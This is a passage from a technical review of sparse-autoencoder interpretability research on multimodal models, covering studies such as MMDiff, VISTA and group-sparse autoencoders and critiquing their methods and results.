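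### Scoring features to filter training data

Lou and colleagues used their SAEs for a different purpose, which was to find training examples that help a model combine images and text. They first gave each feature a cross-modal weight. From 1,000 samples, they took the five text tokens and the five image tokens on which the feature was strongest, paired them by rank, and averaged the cosine similarity of each pair:

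$$\omega_k = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5} \frac{t_i \cdot v_i}{\lVert t_i \rVert \, \lVert v_i \rVert}$$

Here $t_i$ and $v_i$ are the model's activations at the chosen text and image tokens. If the activations point in similar directions, the weight of feature $k$ is close to 1. A training example's score is the sum of the weights of all the features it activates.

A high weight does not prove that the feature has one meaning. The method selects all ten tokens because they activate the same feature, so some similarity between them is already likely. It never compares the content of the text with that of the image. Because an example's score is a sum, examples that activate more features tend to score higher, whatever those features mean.

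The team ranked preference data (pairs of answers, one better than the other) by this score and trained models on the highest-scoring part. A second filter counted the features that were active on both image and text tokens. The best results on LLaVA-Bench, a test of open-ended answers about images, were as follows.

| Model and data | Filter | Data kept | Score | Compared with all data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
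| LLaVA-NeXT, Align-Anything | Cross-modal weight | 20% | 104.20 | 108% |
| LLaVA-NeXT, Align-Anything | Features active on both | 50% | 108.17 | 115% |
| Chameleon, Align-Anything | Cross-modal weight | 70% | 52.13 | 120% |
| Chameleon, RLAIF-V | Cross-modal weight | 10% | 54.23 | 125% |

The gains over the full dataset are large, but the percentages for LLaVA-NeXT are inconsistent. A score of 104.20 at 108% implies a full-data score of about 96.5, while 108.17 at 115% implies about 94. The table also lists the best proportion for each filter, which the team chose using the same benchmark it reports. The comparison with random selection is more reliable, and on LLaVA-NeXT the cross-modal filter outscored random selection at every proportion tried. An existing text-data filter that the team adapted to images had a slightly higher best score but needs an extra trained model.

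It is less clear that the improvement comes from features shared between images and text. A filter that counted active features, ignoring which tokens activated them, also generally beat random selection. The result was similar when the team used SAE features to choose which patches of a photograph to keep. With a quarter of the patches left, the count of active features and the cross-modal score both kept accuracy near 70% on a standard image classification test. The SAE evidently picks out informative parts of a picture, but this does not require shared features. The study reports no steering, so it does not directly test what any single feature does.

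### Features that changed during multimodal training

An SAE trained on a multimodal model contains features inherited from the original language model and features that image training altered. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* describes a method for separating them. *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning* (2026) also recommends SAEs for this kind of comparison, even though they are unstable between training runs.

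The method, MMDiff, adapts an existing text SAE, so each feature keeps its number. The researchers compare each feature's direction before and after the adaptation. They keep the quarter of features whose directions changed most and discard any that are inactive on image questions. This leaves about 5% of the features for LLaVA-MORE, 20% for PaliGemma 2 and 13% for InternVL3.5.

They then look for features tied to one ability, such as judging where objects are. They select features that are active on clearly more tokens for spatial questions than for general ones. The researchers replace the question with a neutral one and drop features that stop activating, because these may only respond to words like "left" or "above". About 60% of the spatial candidates pass this test. One replacement question is about how items are arranged, which still hints at spatial relations, so some dependence on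 wording may remain.

In a further check, they kept the text fixed and changed the image, and the average strength of the selected features fell. This is good evidence that the features depend on what the image shows. The same test would suit emotion features, since it would rule out a feature that is active only because the question contains the word "sad".

To test a feature's effect, the researchers removed its direction from the text tokens at every layer and left the image tokens alone. The figures below are in percentage points, averaged over the strongest reported features.

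| Ability | Model | Average change |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial relations | LLaVA-MORE | −10.1 |
| Spatial relations | PaliGemma 2 | −12.3 |
| Spatial relations | InternVL3.5 | −14.6 |
| Reading text in images | PaliGemma 2 | −16.9 |
| Complying with harmful requests | PaliGemma 2 | −24.0 |

Accuracy on general questions about images changed by no more than 1.6 points. Removing random features from the same layers lowered spatial accuracy by only 0.5 points, so the effects are specific to the selected features. This is the strongest evidence so far that features in a multimodal language model can affect one ability while leaving others mostly intact.

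The size of the effects is harder to judge because the researchers tested each spatial feature on the examples that activated it most strongly and reported the features with the largest drops. A typical feature probably has a smaller effect. For harmful requests, the average effect over all 1,061 candidates was 9.7 points, well below the 24 points for the best feature in each of six categories. Removing some of these candidates also made the model produce broken text instead of a refusal, so a lower rate of harmful answers does not always mean safer behaviour.

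A comparison of two versions of PaliGemma 2 suggests that training on instructions made the spatial features more important. Removing the ten spatial features lowered accuracy by an average of about 3 points in the pretrained version and 12 points in the instruction-trained version. Both versions had already learned from images, so the comparison doesn't show which features came from the original language model. The researchers also chose the ten features for their large effects in the instruction-trained version, which exaggerates the difference.

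The SAE features added less to steering. Ordinary steering vectors, which need no SAE, raised accuracy on spatial relations by 9.0 points when applied at one layer. Spreading them over the layers that MMDiff identified increased the gain to 10.8 points, and adding the direction of an SAE feature increased it to 12.6. For reading text in images, the full method improved on ordinary steering by an average of 1.8 points, but most of that came from one of the five features, and the average improvement for the other four was 0.3 points.

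The researchers also trained an SAE on LLaVA-MORE from a random start, without a text dictionary. Its ten highest-ranked spatial features were all in one early layer and were active on every test example. Removing them had almost no effect on spatial accuracy. The researchers conclude that conventional training does not recover the features that matter. However, they could not apply their main selection rule without an earlier dictionary, so the SAE may have contained useful spatial features that the remaining rule did not select.

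### Mixed results on a radiology model

Microsoft's MAIRA-2 generates reports on chest X-rays. In *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (2025), Bouzid, Bannur and colleagues trained a Matryoshka SAE on the model. This type of SAE nests smaller dictionaries inside larger ones. Using automated labelling, they found features for pacemakers and tubes, for conditions such as fluid around the lungs, and for changes since an earlier scan.

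Steering was less successful. Some features moved the reports in the expected direction, but the team describes the overall results as mixed. An accurate label therefore does not guarantee that a feature can be used to steer the model reliably, even in a specialised model with a fairly narrow range of images and reports. This matters in medicine because strengthening a feature for one finding should not alter the rest of the report.

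### Features that respond to both pictures and words

Olson and colleagues tested whether LLaVA 1.5 uses the same features for a picture of an object and for its name. They asked the model to define a concept, with questions such as "What is a clock?", and recorded the most active features. Then they showed it a picture from the same category and asked for a description without naming the object. For nearly all the categories they examined, the two sets of features overlapped.

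In the picture condition, however, they recorded the features while the model was writing its response. Both sets of features therefore came from activations linked to words, and a description of a clock will naturally share features with a definition of one. The result shows that the picture led the model to the right concept, but it does not show that the features were active on the image tokens. The team presents the overlap as a qualitative, preliminary observation.

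They also compared image patches at the connector's output and at layer 6. The main active areas were the same, but more patches were active at layer 6. This suggests that the model does not immediately turn a picture into something like a sentence, though the evidence is again a set of examples.

For each feature in the SAE from Zhang and colleagues, Lanza and colleagues found the five samples with the strongest average activity on image tokens and the five with the strongest on text tokens. The larger model labelled each set. The researchers called a feature multimodal if two other models, CLIP and ALIGN, both gave the two labels a similarity above 0.8.

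Of the first 5,000 features, 2,291 counted as textual, 470 as visual and 132 as multimodal. About 42% received no usable label. One of the multimodal features responds to pictures of kayaking and to words such as "kayak" and "paddle", and another to breakfast food. Multimodal features clearly exist in some form, but their number depends on the threshold, falling from 223 at 0.7 to 23 at 0.9.

The labels are also not independent, because the larger model received the accompanying question and answer when it labelled the pictures, and the pictures when it labelled the text. In this dataset the text is about the picture, so the two labels can agree even if the feature responds to different things in each. As with MMDiff's text tokens, the words may also carry information from the image. A stricter test would use pictures without related text, and text without pictures.

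The number of multimodal features among the first 1,000 also changed with the data, falling from 19 to 9 on a different set of image questions. The SAE was the same in both cases, so a feature can gain or lose its multimodal label without any change to the model.

The team then steered the model with one feature of each type while it wrote a story about a person. The multimodal feature seemed to change the story most, and all three had more effect when the prompt included an image. Because the team tested only one feature of each type, these results could easily be due to the choice of features. The team also fixed the strengths at 60, nearly 20 times the average, which may push the model far outside its normal range. The team says the findings do not establish a causal relationship.

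In *Line of Sight*, human raters interpreted a feature's image and text examples separately, then judged whether the meanings matched. The share of features with matching meanings rose in later layers. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) reports that standard SAEs on joint embedding models tend to learn split dictionaries, so some separation between images and text is not unusual.

Rajaram and colleagues also tested whether directions taken from text could change what the model reports seeing. They first made steering vectors from pictures of two kinds of object. Adding these vectors to the image tokens worked well. When they steered a picture of hay bales towards "pizza", the model described a picnic, keeping the outdoor setting. About 20 SAE features reproduced most of the effect of such a vector, so the dictionary contained the relevant visual information.

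They then made vectors for the same objects from words, using either the model's output vocabulary or its activations on the object names. Neither kind did better than a random vector. The team attributes this to image tokens coming to resemble text only in later layers, when the model no longer relies on them for its description. If the same holds for emotion, a sadness direction found in text could match an image token in a later layer without affecting how the model describes a sad face.

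## Text-trained autoencoders applied to images

Word-derived vectors failed to change LLaVA-NeXT's descriptions of what is in an image, but a dictionary learned from text might still be able to read image tokens, since reading requires less than steering. Researchers could then look for a feature found in text in a photograph without training a new SAE, which would save a lot of computation. *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders* (Kravets, Li and colleagues, 2026) estimates that Gemma Scope, Google's public collection of SAEs for Gemma 2, took about 20% of the computing power that went into GPT-3. Relabelling the features of the smallest model alone would take about half a million requests to a language model.

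### Text features in Claude 3 Sonnet that respond to pictures

The best-known early result comes from Anthropic's *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), which trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1, 4 and 34 million features. The SAEs' training data contained no images, yet some of the features also responded to pictures. One feature activated on both written mentions and photographs of the Golden Gate Bridge. Another, for backdoors in software, activated on pictures of hidden cameras and of jewellery with a concealed USB drive. The second case is more interesting because a hidden camera looks nothing like computer code and shares with it only the idea of secret access.

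Many features activated strongly on pictures of almost anything, so the team discarded those that were also active on a picture of the singer Taylor Swift. Of the remaining features, the bridge feature ranked first for the bridge picture, followed by two features for places and phone numbers in San Francisco.

These are selected examples. The team doesn't report how many text features work on images, and it measured reconstruction (at least 65% of the variance in the activations) on text. It calls the generalisation to images very preliminary. Outside researchers can't repeat the test because Claude 3 Sonnet is proprietary.

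### Sorting pictures with text features

Chen, Gallifant and colleagues tried the same idea in 2024 on an open model, a small version of LLaVA built on Google's Gemma 2B. The SAEs came from the original text-only Gemma 2B and had 16,384 features each. They presented the results as work in progress.

They tested the features on CIFAR-100, a set of pictures in 100 categories such as dolphins and skyscrapers. For each picture, they ran the SAE on all 576 image tokens and combined the results into one list of feature strengths, either by summing each feature's strength over the tokens or by keeping only the strongest activations. In some runs they recorded only whether each feature was active. They then trained a linear classifier, which gives each feature a weight for each category, to predict the picture's category from its feature list.

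They measured performance by F1 averaged over the 100 categories. The vision encoder alone reached 0.85, and the post reports 0.83 for LLaVA, apparently using the SAE features. A classifier using only the token that marks the end of the image reached 0.48. Layer 10 gave better results than layers 6 and 17, and recording only whether a feature was active worked better than using its strength.

A classifier trained on the SAE's output does nearly as well as one trained on the vision encoder, so the output preserves most of the information needed to tell the categories apart. This doesn't show that the features mean the same thing in pictures as in text, because the classifier never uses their labels. If a feature labelled "legal citations" were active on every picture of a dolphin, it would help the classifier as much as a feature labelled "sea animals". A set of random directions might also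 preserve a lot of the information. The score of 0.48 is a weak baseline because it comes from one token instead of 576. A fairer baseline would use the raw activations at all the image tokens. Rajaram and colleagues did this in LLaVA-NeXT with different pictures. Their linear classifiers, trained on the averaged activations, did about as well as classifiers trained on dedicated image encoders, so high accuracy doesn't require an SAE.

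The feature labels are better evidence. Chen and colleagues removed features that appeared in more than 1,000 of about 10,000 pictures, then listed the features that pictures in a category most often shared. The table gives the top feature's label and how many pictures out of 100 shared it.

| Category | Layer 0 | Layer 6 | Layer 10 | Layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphin | Cooking recipes and server deployment (30) | The title of a book, *The Blue Zones* (25) | Underwater animals and marine research (88) | Ocean animals and their habitats (77) |
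| Skyscraper | Property listings and office space (11) | Magnification and inspection (32) | Physical structures or buildings (68) | Buildings and structures (87) |
| Boy | Sports teams and community organisations (17) | Interior design (52) | Traditional clothing (87) | Clothing (89) |
| Cloud | Possessive pronouns (4) | Weather (24) | Aerial activities (62) | Divine creation and celestial glory (92) |

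The labels make little sense at layer 0 and mostly fit by layer 10, a difference that a classifier score alone would not have shown. Some labels at later layers still fit badly. At layer 12, 89 of the 100 cloud pictures activated a feature labelled as cloud computing. The feature may respond to the English word "cloud" in any sense, or the automated label may be too narrow. In both cases, a text label can be misleading when the feature activates on a picture.

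This design also changes both the kind of input and the language model itself, because LLaVA training adjusts the model as well as connecting it to images. If an SAE feature failed to activate, either change could be the reason.

### Measuring the fit layer by layer

In *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs*, Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025) removed the second change by keeping the language model frozen. They connected a CLIP vision encoder to the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B and trained only a linear projection between them. The resulting multimodal model is usable but modest. On a test of whether a model claims to see absent objects, its F1 was 76%, equal to that of the much larger first version of LLaVA. On a test of reasoning about pictures, it scored 40%, compared with 62% for LLaVA 1.5.

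They could then run the Gemma Scope SAEs on the 256 image tokens at every layer. The first measurement is the average reconstruction error at layer $l$:

$$E_l = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lVert v_l^i - \text{SAE}_l(v_l^i) \rVert^2$$

Here $v_l^i$ is the residual stream at image token $i$, $N$ is the number of image tokens and $\text{SAE}_l(v_l^i)$ is the rebuilt vector.

Since more active features make a low error easier to reach, the second measurement is the share of the dictionary that is active on an average image token:

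$$S_l = \frac{1}{d_{\text{SAE}}} \cdot \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \left(\text{number of active features on } v_l^i\right)$$

where $d_{\text{SAE}}$ is the size of the dictionary. Both papers call this quantity sparsity, although a higher value means that the description is less sparse. In a dictionary of 16,384 features, a value of 0.0048 is about 79 active features.

The third measurement tests the labels. Venhoff and colleagues dropped features active on more than 5% of the pictures or more than 0.5% of the text used for labelling. For each picture, they took the three strongest remaining features and had GPT-4o judge whether any of their labels strongly matched something in the picture.

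For comparison, they also ran text-only versions of the examples, which gave the answer to the question about the picture in writing. This shows what the measurements look like on ordinary text in the same model. It also helps with a small mismatch, since the SAEs were trained on the base version of Gemma rather than the instruction-tuned one.

The error and the number of active features fell, and the match between labels and pictures rose, until all three levelled off around layer 18 of 26. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that image tokens fit the language model's features only in the middle and later layers. The early layers can process the vectors that the projection produces, but a text dictionary can't describe them well there.

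The reconstruction measure isn't normalised, so it depends on the length of the activation vectors, which makes comparisons between layers and between kinds of token less reliable. If every number in an activation doubles and the SAE captures the same share of it, a squared error of 0.25 becomes 1.0. Part of the change in error could therefore come from changes in vector length, but this is unlikely to explain the whole result because the other two measurements agree with it.

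LLaVA-NeXT stops relying on image tokens in its later layers. If Gemma does too, text features become readable on image tokens only when those tokens have little effect on the answer. Venhoff and colleagues did not test this.

### Gemma aligns late, Llama does not

Kravets and colleagues repeated the measurements on three language models and found that late alignment does not always occur. They kept each language model frozen, as before, and tried three vision encoders: CLIP, DINOv2 and I-JEPA. The last two learn from images without captions.

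Gemma 2 2B and 9B behaved roughly as Venhoff and colleagues had described, though with DINOv2 the image tokens came to resemble text only near the end of the network. In Llama 3.1 8B, the image tokens never came to resemble text. Reconstruction error stayed high at every layer of that model, many features stayed active, and the labels of the strongest features seldom matched the picture.

The two teams disagree mostly about how far to generalise from their measurements. Venhoff and colleagues tested one language model and suggested that their result points to a fundamental mismatch between vision encoders and the early layers of language models. In Llama, the mismatch lasted through the whole network. Kravets and colleagues attribute the difference to Llama's internal representations, but it could also come from the SAEs, since those for Gemma and Llama were made by different projects. Testing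 two separately trained sets of SAEs on the same language model would help distinguish between these explanations.

Llama could still use the pictures. With DINOv2 and no extra constraint, it scored 41% on the visual reasoning test, close to Gemma 2 2B's 44%, and it did better than Gemma on the test for absent objects. The image tokens evidently carried useful information that the text dictionary could not capture, so we can infer very little from an inactive text feature in a model like this.

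### Training the projector to fit the dictionary

Kravets and colleagues responded by changing how the model learns to take in images. Their method, VISTA, leaves the vision encoder, the language model and the SAEs unchanged and trains only the linear projector. The ordinary loss, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}$, rewards the projector when the language model predicts the right caption or answer. VISTA adds the SAE's reconstruction error on the image tokens:

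$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} + \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{l \in M} \lVert \text{SAE}_l(e^l) - e^l \rVert^2$$

Here $e^l$ stands for the image tokens at layer $l$, and $M$ is the set of layers where the constraint applies. The team constrained the first five layers. Constraining more layers made the labels fit better up to a point, but the five-layer version stayed closest to the original model's performance. Each training run took about 200 to 290 GPU-hours.

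After this training, image tokens had about the same error and number of active features as text tokens from the first layer onwards in all three language models. To label a token, the team looked up its strongest features on Neuronpedia, a website that publishes SAE features with text labels. For DINOv2 with Gemma 2 2B, the share of pictures where at least one of the three strongest labels matched something visible roughly tripled, to 63% on average. The share was 58% on 500 sketches, paintings and other pictures unlike the mostly photographic training data.

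A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, made these judgements. Having three chances per picture raises the rate, and a very general label could match many scenes. The ordinary projector is a useful comparison because the same model judged its results, and it scored about a third as high. Showing the judge labels from a different picture would also have measured how often labels match by chance.

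To study one object or one face, researchers also need the labels to be in the right place. Kravets and colleagues checked whether the token that most strongly activated an object's feature lay inside that object's outline box. With Gemma 2 2B, the token was inside the box 93% of the time for DINOv2, 70% for I-JEPA and only 20% for CLIP. CLIP's figure was 64% with Gemma 2 9B and 26% with Llama. The team attributes the poor result to CLIP's training, which rewards matching the whole picture to a caption and does little to keep local details in place. Since LLaVA models normally use CLIP, the position of an active feature in those models may be a poor guide to where the object is.

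The constraint had mixed effects on performance. With DINOv2, Llama improved from 41% to 52% on reasoning about pictures, while Gemma 2 2B fell from 43.5% to 42.1%. With CLIP, Gemma 2 9B fell from 50% to 44%. Llama's gain is surprising because the method restricts the projector. The team suggests that the constraint helps the projector learn a better mapping.

### Steering objects in a picture

To test whether text features affect what the models output about an image, Kravets and colleagues edited the image tokens covering objects in 100 photographs. For a cat, for example, they either subtracted the text SAE's direction for "cat" or added the direction for "dog", and left all other tokens unchanged. They made these edits in the first three layers of the Gemma models and the first two of Llama.

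A language model scored each new description 0 if the change failed, 1 if it worked but the description also gained invented details, and 2 if it worked without them. The averages for Gemma 2 2B are below. The last two rows are for SAEs trained on CLIP itself, which need no text dictionary.

| Method | Encoder | Removal | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text SAE, ordinary projector | DINOv2 | 0.22 | 0.06 |
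| Text SAE, VISTA | DINOv2 | 1.43 | 1.46 |
| Text SAE, ordinary projector | I-JEPA | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Text SAE, VISTA | I-JEPA | 0.41 | 0.81 |
| Text SAE, ordinary projector | CLIP | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| Text SAE, VISTA | CLIP | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| SAE on whole-image CLIP vectors | CLIP | 1.06 | 0.65 |
| SAE on CLIP patches | CLIP | 0.65 | 0.99 |

The effect with DINOv2 is large and also holds for the two bigger language models. In Llama, the text directions almost never worked with the ordinary projector (scoring 0.00 for removal and 0.02 for replacement), but after VISTA training they scored 1.29 and 1.56. The low scores for ordinary projectors fit the earlier failure of word-derived vectors in LLaVA-NeXT.

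Kravets and colleagues report gains of 35% for removal and 47% for replacement over the best vision-only methods, but they compared VISTA using DINOv2 with methods using CLIP. When VISTA also used CLIP, it scored lower than those two methods and lower than the ordinary projector. The gains therefore come from combining the training method with a particular encoder, and can't be attributed to the text dictionary alone.

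The comparison between projectors may also be flawed, because the team multiplied every direction by the same factor of 10. If VISTA training makes the image token vectors shorter, the same addition changes them more. Scaling the factor to the length of the vectors would rule this out.

Removals often led the model to invent details. Of the 100 removals with DINOv2, 47 succeeded without invented details and 49 succeeded with them. When the team removed a cat from a couch, the model described a person sitting there in a white shirt and a red scarf. The language model apparently fills the gap left by the subtracted direction with something plausible.

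The team also tried a few abstract concepts, including one emotion. They showed the model an image of a dog playing with a football and asked whether the dog was happy. The model said yes, but when they added the direction for sadness to the tokens covering the dog, it said no. This is a single example with a yes-or-no question, so the same result could have come from a direction that made the model more likely to answer "no" in general. A similar example with sleep is harder to explain that way, because the question offered "awake" and "sleeping" as options and the answer changed to "sleeping".

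### Whether the training creates the correspondence

Part of the evidence from VISTA is circular. Training fits image tokens to the text dictionary by reducing their reconstruction error in the first five layers, and the team then reports that this error is low. The result shows that training worked, but it is not independent evidence that images and text share features.

The matching labels and the steering results are harder to dismiss. The added loss doesn't require a picture of a cat to activate a feature labelled "cat". A projector could lower the error just as well by mapping cats to any other set of text features. The connection comes from the ordinary loss, which requires the projector to produce tokens from which the language model can write "cat". The simplest way to lower both losses may be to produce a token that resembles the word.

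The results are also evidence about the original models, because only the linear projector is trained. Training can't add features to the language model or change what the vision encoder extracts from an image. The results therefore show that a linear map can preserve much of the image information while fitting a dictionary learned from text. This was not guaranteed, particularly for DINOv2, which was trained without captions.

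But showing that a mapping can exist doesn't show that a model already uses it. The evidence on existing models comes from the ordinary projectors, which show late alignment in Gemma and none in Llama. The test on sketches and paintings shows that the trained mapping works on unfamiliar pictures, but not that it existed before training. A more informative control would train a projector to match only the average and spread of text activations, without an SAE. If its labels and steering worked equally well, making image tokens generally more like text would be enough to explain the results.

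VISTA is therefore most useful to someone building a multimodal model who wants to interpret it with a text SAE. If a text feature for sadness activated on sad faces in such a model, the result would not carry over to a model with an ordinary projector.

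## Whether images and text share features in one dictionary

A dictionary learned from text can fit image tokens badly, as it did throughout Llama. Training one SAE on images and text together avoids that mismatch, because the SAE learns to reconstruct both. But the SAE can still learn separate features for images and text, which gives a split dictionary. A researcher might then find a sadness feature that responds only to words, even if the model represents sad faces and sad words similarly.

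### How a sparsity penalty can split a concept

Consider an invented space of two numbers. The first measures how much an input is about dogs, and the second is positive for pictures and negative for text. A photograph of a dog is at (0.8, 0.6) and the caption "a dog" is at (0.8, −0.6). They have the same dog content and differ only in modality, meaning the kind of input. Two dictionaries can describe them:

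| Dictionary | Photograph | Caption | Sum of strengths for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared: dog (1, 0), picture (0, 1), text (0, −1) | dog 0.8, picture 0.6 | dog 0.8, text 0.6 | 1.4 |
| Split: dog picture (0.8, 0.6), dog caption (0.8, −0.6) | dog picture 1.0 | dog caption 1.0 | 1.0 |

Both dictionaries rebuild the two inputs exactly, but the split dictionary has a lower sparsity penalty, so training favors it. A top-k rule with k = 1 also favors the split dictionary, because it still rebuilds the inputs exactly, while the shared one has to drop its picture or text feature, which leaves a squared error of 0.36.

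For 1,000 concepts, a split dictionary needs 2,000 features, while a shared one needs 1,002 (one per concept, plus one for pictures and one for text). This difference matters little when the dictionary is large, as SAE dictionaries usually are. Splitting avoids activating a separate picture feature on each image, but this makes less difference when an image has many concepts, since one picture feature can serve all of them.

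The fixed offset in an ordinary SAE doesn't help here, because it is the same for every input and the two modalities lie on opposite sides of zero. If the SAE instead subtracts (0, 0.6) from pictures and (0, −0.6) from text, both inputs become (0.8, 0), and the dog feature alone is enough to describe each. Whether a dictionary splits can therefore depend on the SAE's design as well as on the model.

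### Most features in CLIP-like models respond to one modality

Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, trained SAEs on CLIP and three other models that place images and text in one space: SigLIP, SigLIP2 and AIMv2. The training data was 600,000 embeddings from COCO, a collection of captioned photographs. For each feature $i$, they calculated a modality score:

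$$\text{Modality}_i = \frac{\text{average strength on images}}{\text{average strength on images} + \text{average strength on text}}$$

A feature that averages 0.3 on images and 0.1 on text scores 0.75. In all four models, the scores clustered near 0 (text only) and 1 (images only), with a smaller group around 0.5. The separation was sharper when the team weighted each feature by its average strength, so the features that contribute most to the reconstruction are nearly all specific to one modality.

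The split between image and text features persists across training runs. The team trained five SAEs of 4,096 features on SigLIP2 from different random starting points. When features were matched across runs, their average similarity was only 0.16 for the full dictionaries but 0.92 for the 512 strongest features, which account for about 99% of the total strength. Changing the training mix from five images per text to five texts per image changed how many features of each kind the SAE learned, but the strongest features stayed much the same. All of these runs used the same kind of sparsity rule, so they can't show whether the rule causes the split.

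Some of the unstable features are coherent but rare, such as those for yaks and Valentine's Day hearts. A feature for nostalgia would probably also be unstable, since photo captions seldom mention it.

The team also tested whether the features' directions distinguish images from text by projecting the embeddings onto each direction and measuring how well the projections separated the two modalities. Many of the strongest features separated them almost perfectly, but a substantial number were close to chance, especially in CLIP and AIMv2. A feature can therefore be active almost only on images even though its direction barely distinguishes images from text.

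The encoder's cut-off explains this, because it turns a small but consistent difference in score into an all-or-nothing difference in activation. In the dog example, a feature with the direction (0.995, 0.1), which is nearly the pure dog direction, has a raw score of 0.856 on the photograph and 0.736 on the caption. If the cut-off for the top k is 0.8, the feature is active only on the photograph.

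A direction that separates images from text with low accuracy doesn't necessarily carry meaning shared by both. It can still represent something that only pictures contain, such as a particular texture.

### The bridge score

To find features that correspond across modalities, Papadimitriou and colleagues compared them in pairs. For image feature $i$ and text feature $j$, the bridge score is

$$B_{ij} = \mathbb{E}\big[z_i^{\text{image}}\, z_j^{\text{text}}\big] \times (d_i \cdot d_j)$$

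The first factor is the average product of the two strengths over matching images and captions, and the second is the cosine similarity of the two directions. The score is high only when the two features are active on matching inputs and point in similar directions.

Suppose two of four captioned photographs show dogs. In the split dictionary above, the dog-picture feature has strength 1 on the two dog photographs, and the dog-caption feature has strength 1 on their captions. The average product of their strengths is 2/4 = 0.5 and their cosine similarity is 0.64 − 0.36 = 0.28, so the bridge score is 0.5 × 0.28 = 0.14. Now add a general text feature that has direction (0, −1) and is active with strength 1 on all four captions. Its average product with the dog-picture feature is also 0.5, but their cosine similarity is −0.6, so the score is −0.30. The cosine similarity removes a pair that occurs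 together only because one feature is always active.

In the real models, high scores often linked one feature to several others. For instance, an image feature for surfboards was linked to a cluster of related text features. Since the strongest features are nearly all specific to one modality, these links may be how the models connect a photograph to its caption.

The bridge score understates how well features for rare concepts match, because it rises with how often the two features are active. A perfectly matched pair that appears at strength 1 in one of 10,000 examples scores only 0.0001. The score also measures only correlation, and the team didn't change one feature to see whether its partner's effects changed too.

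### Clear visual features without shared ones

An SAE can produce well-defined features that influence text without any being shared. The SAEs in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* learned only from photographs. The researchers measured how narrowly a feature responds with a monosemanticity score, an average of the similarity between images, weighted by how strongly each pair activates the feature:

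$$\text{MS} = \frac{\sum_{n \neq m} a_n a_m s_{nm}}{\sum_{n \neq m} a_n a_m}$$

Here $a_n$ is the feature's strength on image $n$, scaled to between 0 and 1, and $s_{nm}$ is the similarity of two images as measured by DINOv2, a separate vision model. The paper's printed formula divides by the number of image pairs instead of the total weight. Dividing that way would give almost any rarely active feature a score near zero, but the paper reports scores up to 1.00, so the researchers probably calculated the weighted average.

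A study with 71 people and 1,000 questions compared the score with human judgement. For each question, participants saw the top 16 images for each of two features and chose the set that looked more focused on one thing. The majority answer agreed with the score 79% of the time overall, 56% when the two features had similar scores, and 94% when their scores were far apart. In CLIP's final layer, about 90% of SAE features scored higher than the original neurons, even when the dictionary was no larger than the layer.

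An SAE limited to one active feature per image had the clearest features but explained only 31% of the variance in the activations, compared with 75% for one with 50 active features.

In steering tests, changing these visual features also changed LLaVA's text. When LLaVA was given a blank white picture and asked for a love poem, strengthening a pencil feature in the vision encoder gradually turned the poem into one about pencils. Lowering the features for knives and laptops removed those objects from descriptions of photographs that contained them.

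For a broader test, the researchers asked LLaVA to name a picture in one word while they fixed one of 1,000 features at a high strength. They then measured the similarity between that word and the images that most activate the feature. On the white picture, steering raised the average similarity from 0.212 to 0.259, about two-thirds of the way to the 0.283 average for correctly matched words and pictures. Because text never passes through the vision encoder, none of these tests can show whether images and text share a feature.

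### Training an SAE to share

Kaushik, Barch and Fanelli (2026), in *Decomposing Multimodal Embedding Spaces with Group-Sparse Autoencoders*, call a dictionary split if no picture and text ever activate the same feature. They prove that if a split dictionary exactly describes matching embeddings with positive similarity, another dictionary exists in which every matching pair activates at least one feature in common. They change the training objective to discourage splitting.

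In the proof, this second dictionary can have one extra feature for every pair in the data, and each embedding can have one extra active feature. For 10,000 pairs and an original dictionary of 8,192 features, the second dictionary could have 18,192 features. The theorem therefore shows that images and text can share features in a sparse description, but not that a small set of general concepts would provide such a description.

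Their method trains on matching pairs and adds a group penalty, where $z_i$ and $w_i$ are the strengths of feature $i$ on the two members of a pair:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{group}} = \sum_i \sqrt{z_i^2 + w_i^2}$$

If a picture and its caption activate different features, each at strength 1, the penalty is 2. If both activate the same feature at strength 1, the penalty is √2, or about 1.41. The method also masks the same random set of features for both members of a pair before applying the top-k rule, so the active features for both come from the same remaining set. Each modality has its own offset.

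In the dog example, the offsets matter more than the group penalty. With a single offset at zero, the shared dictionary has a penalty of 1.13 + 0.6 + 0.6 = 2.33, which is higher than the split dictionary's 2. Separate offsets remove the picture and text features and reduce the shared dictionary's penalty to 1.13. The paper describes the standard SAE as having one offset, so part of the measured gain could come from adding a second.

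Kaushik and colleagues tested the result by classifying pictures and music without further training. They compared the active features of each picture or recording with those of the category names and chose the closest name. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Test | Standard SAE | Group penalty | Group penalty and masking | Original embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 kinds of object) | 65.7 | 80.8 | 84.2 | 91.6 |
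| CIFAR-100 (100 kinds) | 41.8 | 52.6 | 55.4 | 68.7 |
| ImageNet | 30.3 | 35.4 | 37.3 | 68.6 |
| Music genres | 37.6 | 70.5 | 67.2 | 71.0 |
| Musical instruments | 26.5 | 30.3 | 35.4 | 33.9 |

If the dictionary were fully split, every picture would have zero similarity to every name, and accuracy would be no better than guessing. The standard SAE did much better than guessing, so its dictionary was only partly split. Splitting may not explain the large remaining gap on ImageNet, because 32 active features may be too few to distinguish so many categories.

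Splitting can also produce wrong labels. The researchers trained a classifier to recognise blonde hair in photographs, then looked for the SAE features that contributed most to it. They named each feature after the word closest to its direction. The names from the standard SAE included "cactus" and "heron". The group-sparse SAE gave more relevant names and also showed that the classifier partly relied on gender.

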